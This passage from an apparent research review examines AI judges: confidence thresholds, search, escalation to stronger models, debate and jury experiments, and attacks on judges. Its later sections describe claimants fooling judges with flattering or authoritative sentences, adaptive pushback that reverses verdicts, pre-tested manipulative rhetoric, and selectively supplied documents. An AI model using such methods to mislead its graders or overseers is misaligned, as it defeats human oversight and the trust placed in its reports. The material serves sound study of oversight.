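In one example, Qwen3-8B was asked which North African country has a plain green flag and answered "Chad". A judge with 14 billion parameters accepted this from memory and described Chad's flag as a solid green rectangle. After a search, it rejected the answer because the results pointed to Libya, whose flag was once plain green. A judge whose uncertainty is below t₁ never searches, so it can't correct a mistake this way.

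In the main experiment, two models answered 2,000 questions from each of four sets, and four judges with 4 to 14 billion parameters ruled on the answers. The researchers used half of the cases to set the thresholds and the other half for testing, and repeated this with 100 random splits. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B as both judge and claimant. The accuracy figures are for a judge that rules on every case.

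| Question set | Accuracy from memory | Accuracy after search | Coverage at a 20% error limit, memory only | Coverage at a 20% limit, with search | Coverage at a 5% limit, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 71% | 84% | 59% | 100% | 12% |
| NQ-Open | 54% | 79% | 7% | 82% | 0% |
| PopQA | 44% | 88% | 3% | 100% | 0% |
| HotpotQA | 58% | 76% | 5% | 74% | 0% |

The high coverage at the 20% limit comes mostly from better verdicts rather than good abstentions. On PopQA, the judge was wrong on only 12% of all cases after searching, so it never had to abstain to stay within the limit. At the 5% limit, the thresholds have to remove most of the errors, but the judge's uncertainty doesn't separate right verdicts from wrong ones well enough. Even the best of the four judges ruled on only about a fifth of the TriviaQA cases at that limit.

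A better measure of uncertainty can recover some of the coverage. The researchers trained a small addition to the judge that predicts from the judge's internal state whether its verdict is correct. Coverage rose from 0% to 71% on PopQA at the 5% limit and from 4% to 44% on HotpotQA at a 10% limit, but it fell from 12% to 0% on TriviaQA at the 5% limit.

After searching, the judge was less certain in 14% of PopQA cases and 29% of HotpotQA cases, with the other two sets in between. HotpotQA questions require several facts, and a short extract often supplies only one. The judge may have been too sure from memory, so a rise in uncertainty isn't a failure in itself, and the threshold t₂ allows it to abstain in such cases.

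The gain was smaller when the claimant was stronger than the judge. When Qwen3-8B judged answers from Llama-3.1-70B on NQ-Open, searching raised its accuracy from 63% to 71%, compared with a rise from 54% to 79% on its own answers. Coverage at the 20% limit was 47%, versus 82% on its own answers. The larger model's answers were harder to check, even though nobody had asked it to mislead the judge.

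Because search results change, the researchers repeated the TriviaQA and HotpotQA searches about three months later, using the same thresholds. Many of the pages had changed, but average error rates stayed within every limit and coverage changed by at most about six points. The researchers did not test pages planted to support a false answer, which could do more harm than ordinary changes to the web.

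### How much of the gain is secure

Much of the gain in coverage from search also appeared in a control where the judge received the same second prompt with no search results in it. On HotpotQA at the 20% limit, coverage was 5% from memory alone, 57% with the blank second prompt and 74% with real results, so about three quarters of the gain came without any evidence. On TriviaQA, the blank prompt raised coverage from 59% to 83%, and real results raised it to 100%. The paper's discussion overlooks this and gives at most 7% for the controls without search, which is correct for two of the controls but not this one.

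It isn't clear why a blank prompt helps so much. The instruction to rely on search results may make the judge's probabilities more informative even when no results are provided. The paper reports no blank-prompt control for NQ-Open, so some of the rise from 7% to 82% may also have come from the new prompt.

The guarantee also has a gap, because the proof, which uses the exact binomial bound described earlier, covers only a pair of thresholds chosen in advance. In the experiment, the researchers tried every pair on the calibration set and kept the one with the highest coverage among those that passed. With 1,000 calibration cases there can be a million pairs, and some may pass by chance.

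The simplest correction divides δ (the acceptable chance of failure) among the pairs, as Geifman and El-Yaniv did with single thresholds. With δ = 0.05 and a 20% limit, a single pair passes after 14 verdicts without an error, but each of a million pairs would need 76. The correction leaves coverage at 100% on PopQA but cuts it from 74% to 30% on HotpotQA and from 82% to 5% on NQ-Open.

This correction is stricter than necessary, because neighbouring thresholds let through almost the same cases. Coverage with a valid guarantee should lie between the two figures, and the researchers expect it to be much closer to the higher one. Even without the correction, average error rates in the tests stayed within the limits. Still, a developer who needs a guarantee for NQ-Open cannot count on 82%. Testing thresholds in a fixed order, as *Trust or Escalate* does, would be one way to lose less coverage.

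A model also labeled the calibration answers right or wrong, by comparing each one with a reference. When the researchers required an exact wording match instead, the 14-billion-parameter judge's coverage on NQ-Open at a 15% limit dropped from 56% to 0%, because correct answers worded differently counted as wrong. The paper recommends human review for the cases left at the end, but the experiment excluded them, so it cannot show how many a person would get right or what the review would cost.

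### Accept when confident, otherwise ask GPT-6

When a search is unlikely to help, as with a mathematical proof, the judge can pass the case to a stronger model. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with JEV, a commercial model from TypeSafe AI that gives a probability for each possible verdict and writes no text. JEV cost $0.044 per 1,000 verdicts and took a median of 0.15 seconds. The doubtful cases went to GPT-6 Astra, which cost $12.18 per 1,000 verdicts and took a median of 1.89 seconds.

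On ordinary comparisons between two answers from the RewardBench benchmark, JEV and GPT-6 were each right 92.5% of the time when working alone. On JudgeBench, which has harder questions in mathematics, coding and reasoning, JEV was right 79% of the time and GPT-6 93%. JEV did well when it could judge directly from the text, such as whether a passage supports an answer, and worst when it had to work something out. On logic puzzles, for example, it was right 68% of the time and GPT-6 96%.

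In the cascade, JEV sees each pair in both orders, and a program averages its probabilities. If the larger average is at least 0.9, JEV's verdict stands. Otherwise GPT-6 judges the pair without seeing JEV's verdict. The researchers chose the threshold on 96 pairs and fixed it before testing the cascade on 1,610 others.

| Test pairs | Share escalated | JEV alone | Cascade | GPT-6 alone | Cost compared with GPT-6 alone |
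|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (1,340) | 24.8% | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 26.7% |
| JudgeBench (270) | 64.8% | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 66.8% |
| Both (1,610) | 31.5% | 90.9% | 93.4% | 92.5% | 41.4% |
| Two new workloads (570) | 74.2% | 76.1% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 75.5% |

Across the 1,610 pairs, the cascade was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 at 41% of its cost. A cascade can be more accurate than its stronger model if the weaker model is sometimes confident and right where the stronger one is wrong. But some of the advantage may come from errors in the benchmark's labels. A member of the team reviewed disputed RewardBench pairs without seeing the labels or knowing which model had given which verdict. The reviewer sided with GPT-6 in 17 of 29 disagreements and with JEV in five. The safer conclusion is that the cascade was about as accurate as GPT-6.

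The procedure for choosing a threshold failed once. When GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-6, the same 96 pairs led to a threshold of 0.7, and the cascade scored 4.8 points lower on JudgeBench than GPT-5.6 alone. Only 32 of the 96 pairs came from JudgeBench, so the easier RewardBench pairs had too much influence.

For the two new workloads, the researchers therefore used 100 labelled pairs from each and a stricter test. For every pair, they scored the cascade +1 if it was right and GPT-6 wrong, −1 if the reverse was true, and 0 otherwise. They then chose the lowest threshold for which

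average score − 1.645 × s/√n ≥ −0.02,

where s is the standard deviation of the scores and n the number of pairs. The subtraction allows for luck in a small sample. On the first workload, a threshold of 0.9 had an average score of exactly −0.02, so it would have passed without the subtraction. With s at 0.14 and n at 100, the left side was −0.043, so the threshold failed and 0.95 took its place. The second workload needed 0.99.

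The cascade then ran on 570 previously unused pairs. It escalated 74% of them and matched GPT-6's accuracy exactly, although JEV alone was 14 points worse. JEV's weaker performance reduced the cost saving to about a quarter, and the median time per pair was nearly the same as for GPT-6 alone. In simulations with about 100 labelled pairs, choosing a threshold by the average alone lost more than two points in about 45% of trials. The stricter test cut this to about 5%.

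Escalation cannot correct a mistake that both judges make. In the main benchmarks, JEV had a confidence of 1 on 2,332 cases. JEV and GPT-6 were both right or both wrong on all but two of these, and according to the labels, they were both wrong on about 50. Some of the labels are probably wrong, though. On factual questions where both judges seemed to be wrong, a reviewer found that the evidence did not support the label in 24 of 26 cases.

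### Wrong answers in a better style

The claimants in these experiments did not try to deceive the judge, but one test comes close to what a misleading claimant might do. RM-Bench contains right and wrong answers to the same prompts, each written in three styles from plain to elaborate. JEV's accuracy fell from 85% when the two answers shared a style to 77% when the wrong answer was the more elaborate one. GPT-6's fell from 92% to 90%.

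JEV's confidence was also less useful when the wrong answer was more elaborate, with an AUROC of 0.76 compared with 0.84 when the styles matched. Of the 1,500 pairs with a more elaborate wrong answer, JEV judged 720 with a confidence of at least 0.9 and got 57 of those wrong (7.9%). When the right answer had the better style, the error rate at that level of confidence was 1.5%.

In this test, a stricter threshold did make the judge harder to mislead, by having it rule on fewer cases. JEV's confidence was at least 0.99 on only 354 of the 1,500 pairs, and it was wrong on five of those, or 1.4%. With that threshold the cascade was as accurate as GPT-6, but it had to escalate 76% of the pairs.

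However, RM-Bench defines its three styles without reference to JEV, so the test includes no answers that a claimant reworded until JEV was confident. Such benchmarks can show how well a judge's confidence identifies ordinary mistakes and how much searching or escalating costs. They can also reveal a weakness, since a judge misled by incidental differences in style would presumably be misled by deliberate ones. But a low error rate is much weaker evidence that a judge is safe against a claimant that adapts to it.

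On some tasks, a judge's confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy even without a misleading style. Li and colleagues asked judges whether 200 chatbot replies contained fabrications, without giving them any reference material. JEV agreed with the human labels on 53.5% of the replies, but its average confidence was 0.91. Its AUROC was 0.498, about chance level, so no threshold would have helped. Escalating to GPT-5.4 would have gained very little, since it agreed with 56% of the labels at an average confidence of 0.96.

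### Requiring evidence before the judge can overrule a majority

If a judge can be confidently wrong, a developer can limit what it may decide, whatever its confidence. Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026), in *When the Judge Should Not Decide*, studied a judge that chooses among several answers to the same question. They made the majority answer the default and put the burden of proof on the judge. For questions with retrieved documents, the system returns:

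- the judge's choice, if it appears word for word in the documents and the majority answer doesn't;
- a newly derived answer, if that answer appears in the documents and neither of the others does;
- the majority answer in all other cases.

In their confirmation test, the researchers fixed the evidence rule in advance and tried it on 30 new questions. The judge, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, answered three questions correctly when it had full control. The majority answer was correct on six, and the evidence rule was correct on eight. The system kept the majority answer on 22 questions and replaced it on the other eight, and it never replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

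The sample is too small to establish an advantage over majority voting. A difference of two questions in this direction or the other would arise by chance half the time. In a larger test on 300 HotpotQA questions, the majority was right on 46, the judge on 47 and the evidence rule on 52. (All the scores are low because the answers came mostly from small models with a known formatting fault.)

Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the limits on the judge, but the rule could also use answers that were unavailable to the judge and the majority. Four of the eight replacements in the small test were newly derived answers. On 500 arithmetic problems, the rule was right 58.2% of the time and the judge 56.8%, but the system recalculated the answer without using the judge's choice, and fell back on the majority answer if it couldn't read the new calculation. The experiments therefore support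 checking answers by other means more clearly than they support restricting the judge.

A document can also contain an answer word for word without supporting it. A history of the Ottoman capitals would mention both Edirne and Constantinople, so the majority answer would stand whether or not it was right. If the claimant arguing for Constantinople supplied the documents, it could quote a description of the sultan's court there and leave out every passage that mentions Edirne, so that its answer would pass the check and the right one would fail. The rule offers protection only if the claimant doesn't control the search that supplies the documents.

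### When there is no better judge to ask

Escalation assumes that a better judge exists, but for some tasks there may be none among the available models. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. They built the test because automating safety research would require models to judge ideas whose value is hard to verify. For the answer key, experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs and uses only labels that the researchers were strongly confident in, by their own report, so they in effect abstained on the rest.

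Baig and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher would agree with the key on 77% of the pairs. Claude Fable 5 agreed with it on 60%. With only 92 pairs, that second figure has a margin of error of about ten points, so the model may have done little better than guessing.

Both the models and the researchers might do better with more effort. A commenter on the post announcing *TASTE* estimated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and noted that Fable 5 had used little computation and no web search. A larger test would also give more precise scores. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has 1,099 machine-learning proposals drawn from conference submissions and uses reviewers' soundness ratings as the answer key. A test of that size would have a margin of error of about three points.

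Abstaining could close the gap only at a high price. Suppose Fable 5 could identify a share c of the pairs on which it was right 77% of the time, and did no better than guess on the others. Its overall accuracy of 60% would then require

0.77c + 0.5(1 − c) = 0.60,

which gives c = 0.37. Even with a confidence signal that separated the two groups perfectly, it could match the researchers on only about 34 of the 92 pairs, and people would have to judge the other 58.

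## Debate experiments: what a judge's confidence is worth after hearing both sides

When no available judge is good enough on its own, a developer can have two models argue opposite sides and then look at the judge's confidence. A confidence threshold helps only if hearing both sides makes the judge more confident in its right verdicts than in its wrong ones. Experiments have produced very different results on whether this happens. In most, the judge also had to pick a side, so we have to infer from the results what abstaining would have achieved.

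### Judges who could ask for another round

In the 2023 experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges could question the debaters and decide after each round whether to pay for another. The debaters, most of them from a university debate team, argued about science-fiction stories that the judge could not read. In each round, a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of verified quotation. Judges competed for the best average score, where

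score = log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × (number of times the judge continued).

A judge who states 50% and stops at once scores −1. Giving the right answer 95% scores −0.07 and giving it 5% scores −4.3, so confident errors are penalized heavily. The formula also penalizes each extra round, so another is worth requesting only if the judge expects it to raise the first term by more than 0.05. A judge who is already 99.5% sure would expect a gain of only 0.045 even from a round that settled the question, and so has no reason to request one, as with the search rules in the section on decision theory.

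The 154 debates lasted 2.7 rounds on average, and each round raised the first term of the score by 0.09, well above the penalty for a round. The 96 consultancies averaged 4.0 rounds, but each round added only 0.01. Judges in the consultancies got 74% of their verdicts right, yet their average score was −1.24, worse than if they had stated 50% at the start. The extra rounds lowered that score by at most about 0.2 points, so confident errors must have cancelled out nearly everything the judges gained from being right.

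Consultancy judges had to get the evidence from the person who was trying to mislead them. In 52% of their mistakes, they failed to get the key passage from a dishonest consultant, though careful questioning sometimes worked. In a debate, the opponent could quote that passage.

Judges had stopped too soon in eight of the debates they judged incorrectly. To prevent such mistakes, Michael and colleagues suggest requiring an extra round after the first one and after any change of mind. If that had corrected all eight mistakes, accuracy would have risen from 84% to 90%. A developer could impose the same rule on an AI judge, regardless of its confidence.

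Debaters can keep arguing without adding evidence. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, 35% of the material it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for people. Judges learned almost nothing from the rounds, and they were about as accurate after debate (78%) as after consultancy (80%).

Elasky and colleagues found that extra rounds of debate helped little, even with much newer models. In their version of debate, one model solves a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic agrees or disagrees with the solution, and a weaker model judges whether it is correct. Where debate helped, removing the rebuttals left 94% to 99% of the verdicts unchanged. In preliminary tests, letting the judge ask questions had no significant effect on accuracy. The results probably differ because this judge could already see the whole problem and the proposed solution, while the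 human debaters could quote passages from a story that their judge had not seen.

### People's confidence after an ordinary debate

Debate improved the calibration of Michael and colleagues' judges, with an expected calibration error of 0.11 compared with 0.17 for consultancy. But the improvement was weakest at high confidence, where a threshold for accepting verdicts would be set. Verdicts with a confidence of at least 95% were right 88% of the time. Accepting only those verdicts would have lowered the error rate among accepted verdicts from 16% to just 12%, more than twice the rate of at most 5% that the judges' stated confidence implied.

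Those judges began with no opinion about the stories. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* tested people with firm views, half of them mainstream and half sceptical, on specific claims about COVID-19. GPT-4o argued both sides over three rounds, citing sources, and the judges could ask questions. In 448 sessions of each kind, the judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. When the consultant argued for the wrong answer, 37% of the final verdicts were right. About half of the judges who had started with the right answer gave it up.

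The paper measures confidence with the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the result, where a right verdict counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better, and debate scored 0.231 against 0.335 for consultancy. A judge who was right 70% of the time and always stated 70% would have scored 0.21. After a debate, people's stated confidence, taken at face value, was slightly less informative than their average accuracy, mainly because they were overconfident when they stated more than 80%. Their more confident verdicts might still have been right more often, since the Brier score penalises overconfidence as well as poor ranking of verdicts.

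Carro and colleagues directly measured what a threshold would do. They analysed verdicts from 507 people on claims about ten subjects that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft. In one debate, one side argued that an American ban in the 1970s had constrained an existing market for supersonic passenger flights. The other argued that the government had only funded exploratory research and then lost interest. About half the participants began with a false general belief, for example that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft.

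Participants chose an answer and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and answered again. After the debate, one group answered a different question about the same subject, which tested whether a corrected belief carried over. In consultancy, participants questioned a single model.

| Procedure | People | Accuracy before and after | Average confidence before and after |
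|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% → 48.8% | 57 → 73 |
| Debate, same question | 92 | 41.3% → 57.6% | 58 → 68 |
| Debate, related question | 89 | 50.6% → 58.4% | 53 → 57 |

Only the gain from debate on the same question was statistically significant. The final accuracies for debate and consultancy are nine points apart, which could be chance in groups of this size, and the debate group started ten points lower. People's changes of answer are clearer evidence. After debate, 19 people switched to the right answer and four switched away from it. After consultancy, 16 switched to the right answer and 18 away from it, yet confidence rose more than after debate.

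To see what abstaining would have done, Carro and colleagues pooled the verdicts of people who had answered the same question after a debate, including some who later discussed the case in a group. The verdicts were 61.3% accurate without a threshold, 74.0% with a threshold of 75, and 75.0% with a threshold of 85, where coverage was 27.6%.

The threshold of 85 improved accuracy, but it withheld about 160 of the roughly 220 verdicts, and 56% of those withheld were right. By Chow's rule, withholding them is worthwhile only if an abstention does less than 44% as much harm as an error. The error rate among the verdicts kept is also uncertain. There were 15 errors in about 60 verdicts, so by the exact bound from the section on statistical theory, the true rate could be as high as 36%.

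### Debates written to exploit the judge

Liu and colleagues, who studied rhetoric that exploits cognitive biases, found no such benefit from confidence. Each of their 369 participants read a six-turn debate about a detective story without seeing the story. One side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Participants then chose a side, rated their confidence from 1 to 7, and earned a $0.50 bonus if they were right.

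In most of the debates, one side used one of four rhetorical techniques: repeatedly returning to facts from its opening, committing a logical fallacy, using professional-sounding jargon, or padding its argument with unnecessary detail. The technique supported the truth in half of these debates and the false accusation in the other half. Together, the four techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for single techniques ranged from 7 to 11 points, but none was statistically significant on its own.

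The 107 most confident participants, who gave ratings of 6 or 7, were right less than half the time. In the manipulated debates, each additional point of confidence was associated with 19% higher odds of choosing the manipulated side, although that result was only just statistically significant. Accepting verdicts only from participants who gave ratings of 6 or 7 would thus have lowered coverage to 29% without improving accuracy.

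Asking people whether a debate looked manipulative would not have helped much either. Participants reported biased arguments in 55% of the manipulated debates and 49% of the ordinary ones. Those who correctly named the manipulated side chose it less often (48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others), but they were no better at finding the culprit. Liu and colleagues had manipulated the true and false sides equally often, so distrusting the manipulated side would hurt about as often as it helped.

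The reasons participants gave were more informative than their confidence. The researchers could code the explanations of 242 participants. Of the 56 who relied mainly on physical evidence, 77% were right, compared with 46% of the others. In a story about a stolen necklace, 29 of the 34 people who relied on physical evidence, such as heel marks in a carpet, found the culprit. Only four of the other 16 did, and many of those 16 chose a colonel whose large pockets could have hidden the necklace. But the researchers noticed the pattern afterwards, and it did not hold in every story. In one about a missing quarterback, people who relied on physical evidence were right less often than the rest.

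### Whether the two results conflict

Confident human judges were right 75% of the time in one experiment and less than half the time in the other. A gap that large is very unlikely to be chance, even with about 60 confident verdicts in one sample and 107 in the other. Differences between the debates are a more likely explanation.

| | Carro and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Facts about science and technology | Culprits in four detective stories |
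| False answer | A plausible statement written for the experiment | The innocent suspect readers were most inclined to blame |
| What debaters could cite | Anything they knew | Facts from the story |
| Deliberate manipulation | None | In 64 of 68 debates |
| Accuracy on all verdicts | 61% | 52% |
| Share of highly confident verdicts | 28% | 29% |
| Accuracy of those verdicts | 75% | Below 50% |

Manipulation explains only part of the difference between the two experiments. In Liu and colleagues' debates without any manipulation, about 51% of the verdicts were right, no better than guessing. The false answers had already misled readers who had the full story, and participants in the experiment saw only the facts the two sides chose to mention. In the other experiment, a debater defending the truth could bring in outside facts that its opponent could not easily explain away, such as the start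 of Concorde's commercial service in 1976. A judge's confidence seems informative when the honest side has something to say that the dishonest side cannot match.

Liu and colleagues tried each manipulated debate on six AI judges and kept it only if at least one judge moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. Otherwise they generated a new version. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of rhetoric that had already passed a test, not the average effect of jargon or padding. That makes the figure more relevant to a judge facing a claimant that can test its arguments beforehand. It probably understates the effect such a claimant could have, because Liu and colleagues screened only lightly and did not tailor the arguments to individual judges.

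Participants were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. But the truthful side always spoke first in the same two stories and second in the other two, so the gap may only mean that the stories where it spoke first were easier.

The two experiments are compatible, and together they count against using a fixed confidence threshold. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, 29% of participants were highly confident after manipulated debates and 29% after ordinary ones, so manipulation did not lower confidence in a way that a threshold could have detected. If a developer calibrated a threshold on debates like those about supersonic aircraft, and later debates began to resemble the detective stories, confidence alone would not reveal the change.

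### AI judges after a debate

Carro and colleagues also ran the debates with AI judges, presenting each debate twice with the two sides in opposite orders. These are the results for commercial models that received no instructions about what to believe:

| Judge | Accuracy before and after debate | Average confidence before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85% → 90% | 87 → 87 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% → 96% | 96 → 97 |
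| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% → 91% | 95 → 95 |
| GPT-4o | 86% → 85% | 89 → 90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% → 79% | 86 → 85 |

Only GPT-5.2's change was statistically significant, though Claude's came close. The judges probably knew most of the facts from training, which left the debate little to add. Their average confidence hardly moved, whether accuracy rose by five points or fell by six. (All five are older models, and a current judge might gain or lose less.)

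Small open models did worse. Gemma-3-4B's accuracy fell from 72% to 48%, largely because it favoured whichever side went first. It was right in 68% of debates when the truthful side opened and in 27% when the order was reversed. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 83% and 42%.

By these figures, if the judges abstained whenever swapping the order changed their verdict, Llama would rule on at most 59% of the debates and be right on at least 72% of those, up from 63% when it ruled on everything. Gemma would rule on at most 60% and be right on at most 46% of those. Consistency is a useful signal for a judge that is usually right once the effect of order is removed, but Gemma was consistently wrong more often than consistently right.

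To study judges that start out wrong, Carro and colleagues instructed models to hold a true or a false general belief about the subject. In panels of these judges, confidence after the debate separated right from wrong verdicts well when the belief was true, with AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.89. When the belief was false, the AUROCs fell to 0.10 to 0.37. Those judges were more confident when they were wrong, so a confidence threshold would have discarded mainly their right verdicts. Agreement with the assigned belief added 10 points to a judge's confidence, while being right added only 3.5. The models were told to answer from the assigned perspective but revise it for strong reasons, so they may partly have been following instructions rather than expressing conviction. A judge that had picked up a false belief in training might behave differently.

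Whether debate helps an AI judge seems to depend on the critic and on how the judge handles its objection. Elasky and colleagues measured accuracy with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies correct and incorrect solutions. Compared with consultancy, debate raised macro-F1 by 14.0 points when Gemini 3 Flash judged Gemini 3.1 Pro and by 15.7 when Claude Opus 4.5 judged Opus 4.6. When a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters judged one with 122 billion, the gain was 14.0 points with one prompt and 7.3 with a simpler one. Two other pairs showed no significant change. Where debate helped, the share of wrong solutions the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 points.

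In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objection for itself. In the other two pairs, the critic had no such advantage, and judges often summarised its opinion instead of testing it. A review of gpt-oss-20B's correct verdicts as judge found that it had worked through the solution itself in 82% of those it gave after consultancy, but in only 31% of those it gave after debate.

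Elasky and colleagues did not report results by the judge's confidence, so their data don't show what a confidence threshold would have achieved. Their results do suggest that a developer could instead let a verdict stand only if the judge's reasoning includes a check the judge made itself. But the reported checking rates cover only correct verdicts, so they don't show how many wrong verdicts would also pass. The successful judges' macro-F1 scores were within three points of their critic's, so their verdicts may be little safer than the critic's if the critic is unreliable.

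### Juries and weighted votes

Carro and colleagues also sorted 216 of their human judges into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, and treated each group as a jury. The majority vote was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. Giving more weight to confident jurors raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

The weighted vote was the most accurate procedure tried with people, but nearly all of the improvement came from the debate. After the debate, weighting the votes raised the number of correct groups from 45 to 47. Three jurors who were each right 61% of the time and erred independently would reach a correct majority about 67% of the time, so voting added less than it ideally could, which is unsurprising when all three have read the same arguments.

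When people discussed the case in small groups for three to ten minutes, their average confidence rose from 66 to 71, but their accuracy did not improve, going from 63.0% to 62.2%. A fixed confidence threshold would probably have let more verdicts through after the discussion.

Discussion among copies of one AI model could lower accuracy, which fell from 49.0% to 44.0% when three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus. The drop was concentrated in panels where most members had been told to hold the true belief. Accuracy in those panels fell from 92.6% to 81.9%. About 4% of panels never agreed, and the researchers counted those as wrong. If a system could abstain, a failure to agree would be an obvious reason to do so.

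Panels of seven that mixed models from several companies improved in accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% during discussion. Judges in the minority on these panels gave up a wrong answer 27.8% of the time and a right one 11.1% of the time. In panels of seven copies of Claude, they gave up a wrong answer 8.6% of the time and a right one 16.5% of the time. The mixed panels also had varied demographic personas, so the benefit may not come from the models alone. Confidence was a poor guide to correctness after discussion, with an AUROC of about 0.6 in the mixed panels and slightly below 0.5, which is chance level, in the Claude panels. Increasing a panel from three judges to seven did not reliably improve accuracy.

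### Handing the case to a person

These experiments give mixed support to developers' common practice of sending doubtful cases to a person. On Carro and colleagues' questions, commercial AI judges without assigned beliefs were right 79% to 96% of the time after a debate, while people were right 58% of the time. Even people with a confidence of at least 85 were right only 75% of the time. Under Mozannar and Sontag's deferral rule, an AI judge should defer to a person only when it is less likely than the person to be right. If GPT-5.2 were guessing on a tenth of its cases and could identify them, sending those cases to these participants would raise overall accuracy by less than one percentage point.

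The participants had no special knowledge of the subjects, and the researchers told them not to look anything up. A careful developer would hire experts and let them use a search engine, and those reviewers should do better. The experiments are evidence against sending cases to whoever is available, and against assuming that a debate transcript will make up for missing expertise.

People had an advantage over AI judges on questions where the judge started with a false belief. After debate, 44% of these people answered correctly, compared with 6% to 27% of commercial AI judges told to hold the false belief. A person would therefore be most useful when the AI judge is firmly mistaken. But the AI judge's confidence tends to be high in those cases, so a rule that defers only at low confidence would keep many of them from reaching the person.

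Disagreement between a person and a model may be a better reason to withhold a verdict. In the COVID-19 debates, human judges were right 70.1% of the time and GPT-4o 69.8%, and the two agreed on 67.9% of claims. If these figures come from the same sessions, both were right on about 54% of claims and both wrong on 14%. A system that ruled only when they agreed would decide 68% of claims and get about 79% of those right. If their errors were independent, it would get 84% right, so their mistakes must have overlapped more than independent ones would. The rule also requires a person to judge every case, which removes much of the reason for having an AI judge.

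All these coverage figures come from judges, human or model, who could not decline to give a verdict. Carro and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, Elasky and colleagues and the COVID-19 researchers all made judges choose between two verdicts. Michael and colleagues' judges came closest to abstaining, because they could report 50%. The researchers hoped this would let a judge remain unsure, instead of confidently wrong, when neither side could make its case clear.

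Letting the judge remain unsure also changes what debaters try to do. In that experiment, a debater's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to the debater's answer. Raising that probability from 10% to 50% gained a debater 2.3 points, while raising it from 50% to 90% gained only another 0.8. Even a debater with no hope of winning therefore had a strong incentive to create doubt. Creating doubt helps a debater much less when the judge has to pick a side, so forced-choice experiments probably underestimate how often a claimant could get the judge to abstain.

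## Adversarial experiments: claimants prompted or trained to mislead the judge

A claimant can get past a judge by creating doubt or by making the judge confident in something false. Most of the claimants described so far either were not trying to create false confidence or could not adapt to the judge, so the results may make judges look safer than they are. Other researchers have deliberately attacked AI judges, some with persuasive wording and some with models that learn from the judge's verdicts.

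### Persuasive wording and pushback

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, tested whether adding a sentence with no mathematical content could raise the score of a wrong solution. They took up to 100 questions from each of six mathematics benchmarks and had GPT-4o write solutions with deliberate mistakes. Fourteen AI judges scored these from 0 to 5 for correctness, with and without an added sentence that flattered the judge, appealed to authority or used one of five other persuasion techniques. Scores rose by up to about 8%. GPT-3.5-turbo's average on one benchmark, for example, went from 3.88 to 4.19. GPT-4o was least affected, but its scores still rose by up to 4.2%. Larger models were not much less susceptible than smaller ones, and warning the judge in its prompt removed only part of the effect.

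These effects are small compared with the judges' ordinary errors. Without any persuasion, Qwen2.5-72B gave the wrong solutions from one benchmark an average of 3.48 points, and the most effective technique added only 0.11. Some of the 3.48 points may be partial credit for mostly sound reasoning, but a developer who set the pass mark at 3 would probably have accepted many wrong solutions even without persuasion. An extra tenth of a point matters only close to the pass mark. However, the persuasive sentences came from fixed templates, and a claimant that could see the scores and try again would probably raise them by more.

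*Jagged Judges*, a paper from Meta, tests newer models against claimants that argue back. In *Jagged Judges* (2026), nine judges, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, first ruled on borderline cases, such as whether a chatbot's reply was safe or whether a person had written a text. They then faced ten rounds of pushback. By the tenth round, scripted objections had reversed 24% to 44% of the yes-or-no verdicts, depending on the script. Another model that adapted its arguments to the judge's replies had reversed 54.5%. (The paper's summary gives higher figures for the adaptive model, 62% to 91% depending on the task, apparently from a broader way of counting.)

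Where the right answer was known, 70% of the verdict changes under adaptive pressure moved away from it. So when a judge changes its verdict under pressure, the new one deserves no extra trust. The 70% figure isn't evidence that true verdicts are easier to overturn than false ones, because the pushback always went against the judge's first verdict. If the judges had started out right on 70% of the cases, reversing verdicts at random would have given the same figure.

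A developer can predict to some extent which verdicts will change under pushback. Verdicts changed more often when the nine judges had disagreed before any pushback, with an average correlation of 0.59. Asking one judge the same question repeatedly predicted changes less well (0.42), as did swapping the order of the arguments (0.37). Claude Opus 4.6 was the most consistent judge when nothing relevant had changed, reversing only 2% of its verdicts, yet it was the fourth easiest to persuade under sustained pressure. A consistency check like SCOPE's therefore cannot establish that a judge will resist a persistent claimant.

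Restricting the judge to clear cases may not be enough either. Scripted objections worked less often on an ordinary sample from one safety dataset than on the borderline cases, but the adaptive model succeeded about 70% of the time on both. The simplest protection is to give the claimant no chance to reply after the verdict. Most AI judges already work this way, but a developer who adds an appeals process would expose the judge to such pressure.

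### A claimant's own confidence

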